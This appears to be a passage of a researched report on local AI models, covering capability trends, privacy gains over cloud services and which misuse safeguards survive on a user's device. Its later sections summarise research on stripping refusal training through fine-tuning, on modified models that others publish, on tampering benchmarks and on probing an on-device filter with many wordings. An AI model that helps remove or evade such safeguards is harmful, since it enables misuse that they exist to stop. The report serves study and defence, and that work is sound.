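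For the reasoning and exam questions, the researchers checked the answers against known solutions. For the chat prompts, another model, GPT-4o, compared each local answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The local answer counted as a success if GPT-4o rated it at least as good. Matching Qwen3-235B is a lower bar than matching the best closed models.

The best single local model succeeded on 23.2% of questions in 2023, 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. "Intelligence per watt", the share of correct answers divided by average power, rose by a factor of 5.3 over the same period. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 1.7.

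The trend is real, but the yearly figures compare models of very different sizes. The 2024 entry is Llama 3.1 8B, which fits on an ordinary laptop, while the 2025 entry is gpt-oss-120B, whose weights take up 63 gigabytes. Models that suit a cheaper machine did less well. Qwen3-4B succeeded on about half the questions, Qwen3-8B on 57.5% and Qwen3-14B on 60%.

The study's headline result is a higher figure, 88.7%, which is the share of questions that at least one of the 20-odd local models got right. To achieve that, a user would have to store all those models and know in advance which one to ask. This way of scoring is also why the local group beat the cloud group on three of the four question sets, since the cloud group had only three models, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge.

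Some of the same researchers have since put the result more strongly. In *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues attribute the 88.7% to models with fewer than 20 billion parameters (weights) that already run on "a single high-end laptop or phone". But the study limited the weights used per token to 20 billion, not the total, so it included gpt-oss-120B, which was too large for any phone.

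Local models did best at chat. The top one succeeded on 88.9% of the ChatGPT prompts but only 64.9% of the reasoning problems. An appendix gives different figures for the best local models of August 2025, 78.2% and 80.9%, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Results on the reasoning problems also varied by subject. At least one local model solved about 80% of those in education, but only about 41% of those in architecture and engineering.

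The study mostly tested models on single questions, but a smaller part tested them as agents, which carry out a task over several steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. On a 128-gigabyte Apple desktop, the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5 completed 14% of the general-assistant tasks and 37.5% of the command-line tasks. It scored only about 2 percentage points higher on a server with eight data-centre GPUs, but the desktop took about 11 times as long.

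### Models that fit on a phone

Results from a gaming card or a 128-gigabyte computer are a poor guide to phones, where the tests in the previous section suggested a practical limit of about 3 billion weights. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran several slightly larger models on an iPhone 16 Pro, which has 8 gigabytes of memory. Qwen3-4B, stored at 4 bits, answered 38% of a sample of their questions correctly and took 37 seconds per question. On the Apple desktop, the same model at the same precision answered 44.5% correctly and took 3.5 seconds per question. The researchers attribute the difference in accuracy to the phone's coarser method of quantisation and its shortage of memory. Also on the phone, Google's Gemma 3 4B answered 32% correctly and IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny 28.5%.

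They report running Qwen3-4B at 16 bits on an iPhone, which is hard to explain because the weights would fill all 8 gigabytes of the phone's memory and leave nothing for the operating system.

Benchmark scores for phone-sized models vary widely. The scores below come from Epoch AI's data. Hunyuan 4B is a small model from the Chinese company Tencent.

| Model | Released | Weights | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
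|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Not published | 49% | 74% |
| Hunyuan 4B | August 2025 | 4 billion | 61% | 52% |
| gpt-oss-20B | August 2025 | 22 billion | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Not published | 85% | 87% |

A phone-sized model overtook GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond within 15 months and nearly matched a model five times its size, but it was still 22 percentage points behind GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, and a small model has less room for facts, which may explain the weaker result. Tuning to the benchmark could explain the strong result on GPQA-Diamond.

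*Pocket Power* (Tunguz, 2026) puts the lag for phones at 23 months, the time between GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 4 E4B, a phone model that Tunguz considers equal to GPT-4o. Tunguz is an investor writing on his blog, and a single pair of models is weak evidence. The figure is plausible for some tasks, but the table suggests that a phone-sized model can match an older frontier model on one test and fall far short on another.

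### Which dangerous abilities fit?

If dangerous abilities followed the general trend, a new one would reach open-weight models within several months and models that run on a gaming GPU within about a year. But none of the scores above measures a dangerous ability directly. GPQA-Diamond includes hard questions in biology and chemistry, so a good score shows some knowledge that would help a person make a weapon. It doesn't show that the model could guide a novice through laboratory work or work out why an experiment failed.

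The command-line tasks come closer to hacking, because the model has to type a command, read the result and decide what to try next. However, they are ordinary computer work, and nobody is defending the system against the model. On the Apple desktop, gpt-oss-120B completed 28% of them and MiniMax-M2.5 completed 37.5%, which suggests that local models can already do some multi-step work but fail at most of it. Local models are probably much better suited to harmful uses that need only one good answer, such as a persuasive message or a short program, than to a long attack in which each step depends on the last.

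Claims that a small model can find flaws in software need careful reading, because the result depends heavily on how much help the model had. If a researcher gives it only the function that contains a flaw and asks what is wrong, the model doesn't have to search through thousands or millions of lines of code, which is most of the work. A good test also includes code without flaws, because a model that reported a flaw everywhere would get a perfect score on flawed code alone. Writing a program that exploits the flaw is a separate and often harder task.

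Results obtained with heavy assistance still matter for security, because a skilled attacker could supply the same help or write ordinary software to split a large program into pieces and pass them to the model one by one. A small model could therefore make an expert faster well before it could replace one. Tests with and without that help measure different things, so a high score on one should not be taken as a high score on the other.

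### Ord's argument that weights will matter less

So far, the lag suggests that frontier abilities reach personal hardware fairly soon. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) gives a reason why these abilities might matter less once they arrive. He starts from reports that AI companies were gaining little from ever larger training runs. The companies could still improve their models by using more computation for each answer, as OpenAI did with o1, which reasons at length before replying.

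A developer pays for training once, and anyone who downloads the weights benefits, but whoever runs the model pays for the computation behind each answer. If new abilities came mainly from using more computation per answer, a downloaded model would offer little to people who could not afford that computation. Ord concludes that open-weight models would then become less useful and less dangerous, and that stolen weights would be worth less.

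Ord offers a rule of thumb for the size of the effect:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

A hundredfold increase in inference computation (two orders of magnitude) improves a model about as much as a 25-fold increase in training computation (1.4 orders of magnitude). A user who can't run the extra inference doesn't get that improvement.

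Ord also describes an exception, in which a developer uses heavy inference during training, keeps the best answers and trains a new model to produce them more directly. The new model's weights then contain the ability, so anyone who downloads them can use it. DeepSeek did something similar when it trained smaller models on the output of its large R1 model. Qwen2.5 32B had scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond in September 2024, and DeepSeek's retrained 32-billion-weight version scored 62% four months later. That version also reasons at length, so its users must still supply part of the extra computation, but it fits on one gaming card.

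Falling costs weaken the argument too. Ord cites an estimate that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 falls about fourfold each year. If the cost of inference at a given level of ability fell as fast, it would offset a hundredfold increase in a little over three years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that local models and hardware gave 18 times as many correct answers per joule in 2025 as in the starting period of their comparison. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, any ability that exists today will soon be very cheap if present trends hold. Dangerous abilities will still be dangerous then, even though the best models will be more capable.

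Small devices generate tokens slowly, which supports Ord's view. A OnePlus 15 reached roughly 30 tokens a second with Llama 3.2 3B on its CPU. At that speed, 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 11 minutes, and longer once the phone got hot. Gpt-oss-120B would need 6 to 8 minutes for the same number of tokens on the MacBook Pro. Data centres can also use each reading of a model's weights to serve many users at once, which a personal device mostly cannot do. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a data-centre GPU used 12 to 20 times less energy per question when it handled 64 questions together.

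But a user can make up for some of this by running the model for longer. A laptop generating 50 tokens a second for eight hours would produce 1.44 million tokens, enough for 72 attempts of 20,000 tokens each, and would use very little electricity. Ord notes that extra inference helps most with problems whose solutions can be checked objectively, such as mathematics and programming. Some searches for software flaws can also be checked, because a crash can confirm that the model has found a flaw. More attempts eventually stop helping, as Ord also points out, and a weak model may fail however many it gets.

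Ord's argument is therefore stronger about how many attempts someone can run than about whether they can run one at all. Running thousands of long attempts at once would take far more hardware than a laptop, but a laptop might be enough for someone with one target and a weekend to work on it.

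## What becomes safer when the model runs on the device?

A local model's main security benefit is that fewer people and companies handle the prompt. In *Online inference with LLMs is a security and privacy risk*, Olejnik argues that people type passwords, medical details and business secrets into chatbots without knowing who receives them, and that providers' promises are hard to check. If the model runs locally, he writes, the data never leaves the device and no third party can access it. He admits that running a model locally requires a powerful computer, with perhaps 64 gigabytes of memory, and some technical skill.

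Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* states that data held only on users' devices has no central point of attack. A thief who wants a million people's chats would have to break into a million devices, unless the devices share a flaw that the thief can exploit on all of them at once.

### One query through a cloud service

Suppose someone pastes a hospital letter into a chatbot and asks what it means. The app encrypts the text before sending it. Some apps send it through a router, a service that chooses a provider for each request and can read the prompt before passing it on. At the provider, the machine that distributes requests among servers may decrypt the text, and Apple warns that such a machine can log thousands of requests while engineers fix a fault. The model needs the unencrypted text to answer. The provider may then keep the exchange for days, months or indefinitely, according to Cybernews'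 *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*.

| Point of exposure | Cloud chatbot | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Device and app | Exposed | Exposed |
| Network | Content encrypted, but packet sizes and timing visible | No traffic from the model |
| Routers and resellers | Can read and log the prompt | None |
| Provider's servers | Process the unencrypted prompt | None |
| Provider's stored logs | Open to staff, courts and thieves | None |
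| Backups and synced histories | Exposed | Exposed if switched on |

In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026), head of research at the security company Dragos, tested whether secrets leak when prompts are sent to cloud AI services. Between July and November 2026, he sent nearly two million prompts containing fake keys, web addresses and other secrets, then watched for anyone who tried to use the secrets. Each secret went to one provider in one request, so its use pointed to the route that had leaked it.

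Moore found signs of break-ins at at least three hosting companies. In the worst case, thieves took a couple of hundred fake keys for Amazon's cloud, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that the provider had rejected some of the stolen prompts before a model ran, which suggests to Moore that the thieves copied them as they entered the system.

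Privacy settings did not reliably help. Moore sent prompts to a Chinese AI laboratory's models with a "no data collection" or zero-retention setting, and systems at the laboratory still opened the secret addresses in about two-thirds of them. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* rightly cautions that the study doesn't show that every provider leaks. Moore recommends that organisations run models on their own infrastructure where they can, and otherwise deal directly with a major provider.

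An organisation's own server can also leak data if it is open to the internet. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on LiteLLM, a gateway that passes an organisation's requests to model providers. The attackers harvested secrets and collected data from the gateway's database.

### Stored chats in court and on the open web

In May 2025, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*). The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI over copyright wanted the logs as evidence. Until then, OpenAI had erased deleted chats within 30 days, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations*. The order applied to ordinary ChatGPT accounts, but VentureBeat reports that it exempted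 Enterprise and Edu accounts and developers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says that its duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025.

The court also made OpenAI hand over some of the chats it held. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that a district judge upheld an order for 20 million anonymised logs. These date from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025). In March 2026 the magistrate judge ordered the company to produce another 88 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The Times says that anonymisation and a protective order protect users' privacy, but TechRepublic says that outsiders can often identify people in anonymised data.

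Most of these users presumably had nothing to do with the lawsuit. If they had used local models, the developer would have had no chats to give the court, although a court could still order a particular person to hand over a laptop.

Other chats have become public by accident. Researchers at Cybernews found 17.6 million files from 302.ai, a service that gives access to many companies' models, in storage that anyone could open. In *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*, Cybernews reports that the files included over 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and birth dates, but says it has no evidence of malicious access. According to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, the researchers found the files in early August 2026 and the storage stayed open for about another month.

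Sharing features are another source of leaks. Anthropic's Claude chatbot lets users turn a conversation into a public web page, and search engines listed some of these pages. Business Standard's *Why publicly shared AI chats can become privacy nightmare for enterprises* reports that the listed pages included medical information and staff performance reviews. This happened without a break-in, and a local app with the same feature could cause the same problem.

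### What encrypted traffic gives away

Someone who watches the network can learn about a cloud chat without decrypting it. Most chatbots send the answer a few words at a time as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not their length, because

size of encrypted data = size of original data + a constant.

An internet provider, a government or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi can therefore record a series of sizes and arrival times, which differs somewhat by topic.

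In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much the sizes and timings of encrypted answers reveal about a chat's topic. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 cloud models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timings of the answers, and tested them on 20 versions of the question left out of the training. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged chats that are about the topic) with recall (the share of chats about the topic that are flagged).

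A real eavesdropper would be looking for a rare topic among many unrelated chats. McDonald and Bar Or estimate that, with 10,000 unrelated chats for each one about money laundering, an attacker could find 5 to 20% of the target chats on 17 models with 100% precision (no false alarms). They acknowledge that this figure needs caution because it extrapolates from a much smaller test. If a classifier that caught 20% of the target chats had wrongly flagged even one of the test's 11,716 unrelated questions, its estimated precision would have been at most about 19%. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the estimated precision falls from 100% to 10.5% when the attacker tries to catch half of the target chats instead of a fifth.

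Providers can add random padding, send words in larger batches or mix in fake packets. Each defence weakened the signal, but none removed it completely. Padding lowered the score for one model from 97.5% to 92.9%, which McDonald and Bar Or think is probably enough to make current attacks impractical. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI deployed fixes in 2025, after the researchers had collected their data, but some other providers declined to. A fully local model sends no answer over the network, so this attack doesn't work on it.

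### The same query on the device

If a local model processes the hospital letter, the text doesn't have to pass through the router or reach the provider and its logs. But malware can still read the letter on the screen, and so can anyone who has the unlocked device. The app can save the conversation and upload it later. A backup may copy the history to a cloud account, and a sync feature may copy it to a shared family tablet. Deleting a chat from the phone doesn't necessarily delete those copies. If the user has turned on Windows' Recall feature, it may also keep a screenshot of the conversation.

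Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of 71 papers, conclude that local inference narrows the attack surface to the device. That helps most when the device is well protected. A person with an old, unpatched laptop might be safer using a major provider, at least against hackers, since a local model doesn't make the laptop any harder to break into. (The section on attacks covers flaws in the local software itself.)

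### A model that keeps working and stays the same

A downloaded model works without a connection. Its developer can't close the user's account, and an outage at a data centre doesn't affect it.

Cloud services can cut people off even when the servers are running. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, measured the usage limits on Apple's cloud service for AI features. One access token was good for about 1,000 requests a day. A second limit could disable a token for one or two months, and the team triggered it with 400 consecutive requests a day. Few ordinary users would send that many, but an automated job easily could.

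A cloud provider can also change its model without telling anyone. Dittmar and colleagues had to repeat some of their questions over about three months to check that Apple's model was still the same. The owner of a downloaded model can keep the file unchanged, which makes it easier to repeat an experiment or rely on a tested workflow, although any faults in the model also remain. Vendor-shipped models are less stable because the vendor can replace them in an update.

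Researchers can study a model more thoroughly when they have its weights. They can run any test without permission, look at the numbers passing between layers and retrain the model to see what changes. Apple's cloud model has no public interface, so Dittmar and colleagues had to turn off two of macOS's security protections, build their own chat program and collect tokens from several devices before they could run a standard benchmark. Researchers who have the weights may still not understand them, and a hidden behaviour may be very hard to find among billions of numbers.

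Vendor-shipped models may be harder to inspect than downloaded ones. About half of the defences that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed are meant to protect the developer's intellectual property, and a defence that stops a competitor from copying a model can also stop an independent researcher from inspecting it.

### Detecting scams and malware on the device

Some security tools have to process material that people would rather not upload. A scam detector analyzes a phone conversation, a deepfake detector examines the faces and voices in a video call, and a malware detector may have to read private files or monitor what programs do. A local model can do this without sending the material to anyone else, and can warn the user during the call. Google offers on-device scam detection for calls on its Pixel phones.

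These tasks suit an NPU because they have a long input and a short answer ("scam" or "not scam"). At the rates Cai and colleagues measured on the OnePlus 15, Qwen2.5 1.5B running on the NPU would read a 1,000-token transcript in about 0.7 seconds. Reading it and giving a one-token answer would use roughly 6 joules, less than 0.01% of the energy in a typical phone battery. Turning the speech into text takes extra energy.

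Accuracy is a bigger problem than cost, because most calls aren't scams. Suppose one call in 200 is a scam, and a detector catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of honest calls. In 10,000 calls, it would catch 45 of the 50 scams but also raise about 100 false alarms, so more than two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong. These rates are made up, but they show why a detector's accuracy on a test with equal numbers of scams and honest calls can mislead.

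Criminals can also buy the same phone and adjust their script until the detector no longer flags it. About a third of the attack papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed concern inputs designed to fool a model, and none of the defence papers address this. A cloud detector is harder to practise against, because its operator can notice repeated attempts and change the model.

All this assumes that the user chooses to run the detector and receives its warnings. The section on governments discusses compulsory scanning.

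### Attested cloud inference

Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024, is an attempt to get the privacy of a local model from a larger one in a data centre. End-to-end encryption alone can't do this, since the model has to read the prompt. Apple instead limits what the server can do with the prompt and lets the user's device check the server's software:

1. The device obtains one-time tokens that show it may use the service. Apple issues them with blind signatures, which let it approve a token without being able to recognise it later.
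2. The device receives the keys of a few servers and checks each server's attestation against a public log of approved software.
3. It encrypts the prompt so that only those servers can read it, and sends it through another company's relay, which hides the device's internet address from Apple.
4. A server decrypts the prompt, answers it and deletes it. The server has no remote login for staff and no general-purpose logging.

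Attestation gives the user evidence that the server is running a listed version of the software, so Apple couldn't secretly substitute a version that saves prompts. It doesn't prove that the listed version is free of flaws. The user must still trust the hardware, and trust the relay company and Apple not to combine their records. Apple promises to publish each version within 90 days of listing it, so a version may be in use before outside researchers can examine it.

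Researchers can test the software in a virtual environment, but they can't compile Apple's source code and confirm that the result matches the published program, because Apple releases only part of the code and its builds aren't reproducible. This matters because the live service did not always behave as Apple's code and documentation suggested. Dittmar and colleagues could use a "one-time" token two to five times. The service also accepted a longer-lived token with an invalid signature, although the published code contains a check for that.

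Neither of these flaws exposed another user's prompt. A third flaw is more relevant to privacy because an extra value stored with each token can be used to link requests from the same device. Only the server that handles a request receives everything needed to link it to others. In response to the researchers, Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

In 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple still controls the software, but the system now also depends on Nvidia's graphics processors, Intel's processors and Google's security chip. For the parts that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the protections during the summer preview, so early users did not have all of them.

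PCC is still much better for privacy than an ordinary cloud service that only promises not to keep prompts. It may be the best option for a user who needs a larger model than the phone can hold. But it guarantees less privacy than local execution, where the prompt doesn't have to reach a server.

### Does the data really never leave the device?

The claim is true of a local model but may be false of the product that contains it. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, uses both local models and PCC. Dittmar and colleagues checked which features used which on macOS 15.4:

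| Stayed on the device | Went to PCC |
|---|---|
| Proofreading and rewriting | Summaries, key points, lists and tables |
| Changing the tone of a text | Custom writing instructions |
| Automatic previews in Mail | Full summaries and smart replies in Mail |
| Image generation and photo clean-up | |

The system chose between local and server models without telling the user, and it had no setting to allow only local models. Someone could therefore proofread a contract locally, then ask for a summary and unknowingly send the whole contract to a server. The researchers' claim that turning on Apple Intelligence sends all of a user's emails to PCC for summarising is probably too strong, because their own table lists Mail's automatic previews as local.

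Hybrid systems tend to send harder requests to the larger cloud model, and those may well include the longest and most sensitive documents. A local model that can search the web also sends its search terms off the device, which may reveal the subject of a private conversation.

If a feature still works in airplane mode, its model probably runs on the device, but the app could save the conversation and send it when the connection returns. An organisation that can't allow this has to block the app's network access permanently or monitor what the app sends.

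## Which safeguards depend on a cloud provider, and which survive on a user's device?

The logs that can expose a user's private conversations also help a cloud provider catch people who misuse its models. Most other safeguards around a cloud model depend on servers that users must go through and cannot change. Running a model locally avoids those servers, which protects users' privacy but also removes most of the checks on misuse. The remaining safeguards depend on who controls the software on the device and on what the developer has built into the weights.

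### What a provider does around one request

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares the controls that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock described in their documentation in May 2026. Vertex AI and Bedrock are cloud platforms that also offer other companies' models. A request from a business customer may go through these steps:

1. The provider identifies the account from a key sent with the request. In some circumstances Anthropic also asks for an identity document.
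2. It checks the account's quota. Anthropic's first tier of customers can send 50 requests a minute, and its fourth can send 4,000.
3. A filter may read the prompt. Vertex AI checks images sent to Anthropic's models for child sexual abuse material, in addition to Anthropic's own checks.
4. The model answers or refuses. If it asks to use a tool, the provider can compare the request with a list of permitted actions or ask a person to confirm it.
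5. A filter may read the answer. Vertex AI's customers can choose how strictly it blocks hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content.
6. The provider logs the exchange. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps its standard ones for 90.

If the provider finds a pattern of abuse in the logs, it can slow, suspend or close the account. It can also change the model or its filters, and every customer gets the new version with their next request. Eventually, it can withdraw the model.

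These controls have gaps even in the cloud. OpenAI's moderation filter is free, but it is a separate service that developers have to remember to use, and Amazon charges for its filter. Only OpenAI provides a ready-made sandbox, an isolated space where an agent can run programs without affecting the rest of a computer. The other three vendors mostly leave sandboxing to their customers. Some customers can arrange for OpenAI to keep no record of their prompts, which gives them more privacy but leaves less for an investigator to find.

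### Do these controls catch misuse?

A provider's documentation can show that a control exists, but not how often it works. Ansari gives no figures for how much misuse the four vendors catch.

There is evidence that cloud providers catch some misuse. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that state-backed groups, including some linked to Russia and North Korea, had tried to use GPT-4 to research software flaws, deceive people and write code. The companies could study this activity only because it went through a cloud service. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites the report and warns that a provider might not detect the same groups if they used local models.

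Such cases don't tell us what share of misuse providers catch, since

detection rate = misuse caught ÷ (misuse caught + misuse missed),

and nobody knows how much they miss. A provider could get a rough estimate by having testers send harmful requests from ordinary-looking accounts and counting how many its staff or software noticed.

Rate limits are easier to check from outside, as Dittmar and colleagues did with Apple's cloud service.

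In an informal test in May 2025, Sokhansanj asked cloud and local models to write election disinformation. The cloud services refused, except for Mistral's chatbot, which complied for an American election but not a French one. Local models on a MacBook Pro generally complied, sometimes adding a warning. But when asked for violent political content, most of the local models refused too.

Sokhansanj doesn't present this as a rigorous test. It compared different models, so the results may reflect how each developer trained its model as much as where the model ran. But they suggest that models running on a laptop still refuse some requests, at least if the user hasn't modified them.

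### Twenty mechanisms and the people they have to stop

Ansari divides the controls into 20 mechanisms. Six are for monitoring, such as counting the tokens in each request. Seven are for verification, which gives others a reason to trust what the provider reports, for example through attestation. The other seven, such as filters and rate limits, are for enforcement.

Fifteen of the 20 have a "commercial substrate", meaning that at least one major vendor already uses the underlying technology. Two more need only integration, two need years of research, and one is speculative. But the underlying technology may be far from a complete safeguard. For example, vendors already publish the results of tests of their models' capabilities, but outsiders have no cryptographic proof that the results are genuine.

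Ansari then assesses whether each mechanism could stop a user, who sends prompts to a model, and whether it could stop a deployer, who runs the model and can offer it to others. The table shows how many of the 20 mechanisms Ansari rates as adequate against each.

| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability, such as a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |

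Providers built most of these controls to stop ordinary users, and the controls work best for that. Most rely on the deployer to cooperate, so they work badly against a state that runs models on its own servers. Seventeen are inadequate against such a state, and three offer partial protection: attestation, cryptographic signatures on tool calls, and rate limits.

Even the partial rating for rate limits seems too high. Ansari reasons that such a deployer must still use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. A state with its own servers and a downloaded model would not need a commercial platform.

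Another weakness is that Ansari based the ratings on documentation from four commercial vendors, and searched it by keyword instead of reading it in full. A second person re-rated the readiness of seven mechanisms and gave five the same rating, but nobody independently checked the ratings in the table above.

The study treats local models as a gap in its coverage and does not rate them separately. The 13 mechanisms that can stop a low-capability user of a cloud service may therefore do nothing to stop the same person if they use a downloaded model.

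### When the user is also the deployer

In the cloud, the deployer and the user are usually different parties, so the deployer can restrict the user with a filter or a quota. A third party, the fine-tuner, may train the model further, often through a service the provider controls.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model to a laptop can be its user, deployer and fine-tuner at once. They write the prompts, choose the software that runs the model and can change the weights, so they can also remove any filter or quota.

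When a vendor ships the model or an app includes it, the vendor or developer controls the software around the model, so the roles stay separate. But a determined owner might tamper with that software, much as Dittmar and colleagues disabled macOS protections to reach Apple's cloud model.

The table applies Ansari's main mechanisms to the three ways a model gets onto a device. The ratings are this reference's own analysis. "Vendor control" means the safeguard survives only if the vendor or app developer keeps control of the relevant software on the device. "Lost" means the user alone decides whether the safeguard applies.

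| Mechanism | Vendor-shipped model | Model inside an app | Downloaded model | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records and request logs | Vendor control | Vendor control | Lost | The software has to send reports, and the device has to go online |
| Account checks and access control | Vendor control | Vendor control | Lost | An app can require a login, but a file of weights works without one |
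| Input and output filters | Vendor control | Vendor control | Lost | The user can run the downloaded model without the filter |
| Rate limits | Vendor control | Vendor control | Lost | Only the hardware limits how much the model can write |
| Regional restrictions | Vendor control | Vendor control | Lost | The file works in any country |
| Tool permissions and sandboxing | Vendor control | Vendor control | Vendor control on most phones, lost on most PCs | A phone's operating system can confine an app whatever model it runs |
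| Attestation of which model ran | Vendor control | Vendor control | Lost | It needs protected hardware and someone else who insists on the proof |
| Published capability tests | Survives | Survives | Survives until someone changes the weights | The results describe one version of the model, wherever it runs |
| Suspension, patching and withdrawal | Vendor control | Vendor control | Lost | The publisher has no access to the user's copy |

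A vendor could restore much of the monitoring by having the device report what people type, but that would give up the main privacy benefit of local execution. The vendor could instead run a filter on the device and report nothing. Someone trying to get past that filter could then try thousands of wordings without anyone noticing, whereas a cloud provider might suspend the account after a few dozen.

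Cloud controls still apply to any question that a local assistant passes on to a cloud model.

### Refusal training and separate filters

A developer can teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding the answers that human reviewers prefer. This training changes the model's weights, making it more likely to refuse similar requests. The downloaded file contains these weights, so the safeguard works without an internet connection.

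A separate filter is another program, often a small model, that reads the prompt or the answer and can block it. The provider can improve the filter without retraining the main model. As Ansari points out, modifying the main model doesn't disable an external filter unless the person modifying it also controls the platform. On a personal laptop, that person controls the platform and can leave the filter out without retraining any model.

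Removing the refusals takes more work, but anyone who has the weights can do it through further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and others, who found that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's abilities in place and adds a thin "wrapper" on top. A model trained to refuse questions about a subject may therefore still contain knowledge of it, so someone who retrains the model wouldn't have to teach it the subject again.

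Sokhansanj cites researchers who removed nearly all the safeguards from models with up to 70 billion weights on a budget of less than $200.

Many users don't need to do this themselves, because other people publish modified models. Sokhansanj tested a modified version of Qwen3-8B, which produced violent instructions when most of the unmodified local models refused. Skill is therefore a weaker barrier than Ansari's categories might suggest, because people with little skill can download models that others have modified.

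### Can developers make refusals harder to remove?

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusal training last, but none has yet held up well against a determined attacker. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. It applied nine kinds of tampering to each model, some meant to remove refusals and others using harmless training data, and searched for the most damaging settings for each.

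An automated grader scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, the test of general knowledge and reasoning used earlier. Without that rule, some models complied with almost anything but had lost much of their ability. Qwen3-8B's score, for example, fell from 59% to 18%.

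Attacks could push all 21 models above 0.74 on the harmfulness score without breaking that rule. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models were no more resistant in a preliminary test, where Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 and the 8-billion-weight version reached 0.83 under the same type of attack.

Five of the 21 models already had extra training designed to resist tampering. One of these defences, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But even before any attack, the model with TAR scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the ordinary version, so few people would choose it for everyday work.

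Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences to three models. Two of the defences severely damaged the Llama models' abilities, and four made almost no difference to the average harmfulness score on two of the three models. TAR lowered the average score slightly on one model, from 0.85 to 0.79.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with only 2% harmful training data and a short training run. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might help a company that accidentally trains a model on a few harmful examples. But against the full-strength version of the same attack, the score stayed at 0.82 or higher with every defence they tuned.

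Even training a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. A company that trains a local model on its own documents could make it less cautious without realising it, so the company should repeat its safety tests afterwards.

These results show that refusals are fragile, but not that the modified models are dangerous. The grader gives high scores to convincing answers, which may still be wrong, and many of the models are quite weak. The same fragility would be far more worrying in a much more capable model.

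### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon, then trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch.

The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list. One version removed all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In another, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

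The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed subjects, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities. They still did poorly after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about those subjects. They were more than ten times as resistant to this training as models with defences that the researchers had added after training. This is probably because an attacker has to teach a filtered model something new, while a model with only refusal training already has the knowledge.

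A filtered model can still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. This is an important weakness for local use, because the user is free to connect such a tool. Another technique, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped with this problem. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with documents.

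It is also unclear how well the results carry over to stronger models. The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it scored 50% on a four-option multiple-choice test about dangerous biology, where guessing would score 25%. The test used harmless questions as a proxy for weapons knowledge.

Filtering training data is probably better suited to keeping out specialised facts than to preventing harmful uses of ordinary skills, such as writing a deceptive message. Removing everything that could help with deception would also remove much of what makes a language model useful. Developers have to filter the data before training, so filtering can't change models that people have already downloaded.

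### A downloaded model cannot be recalled

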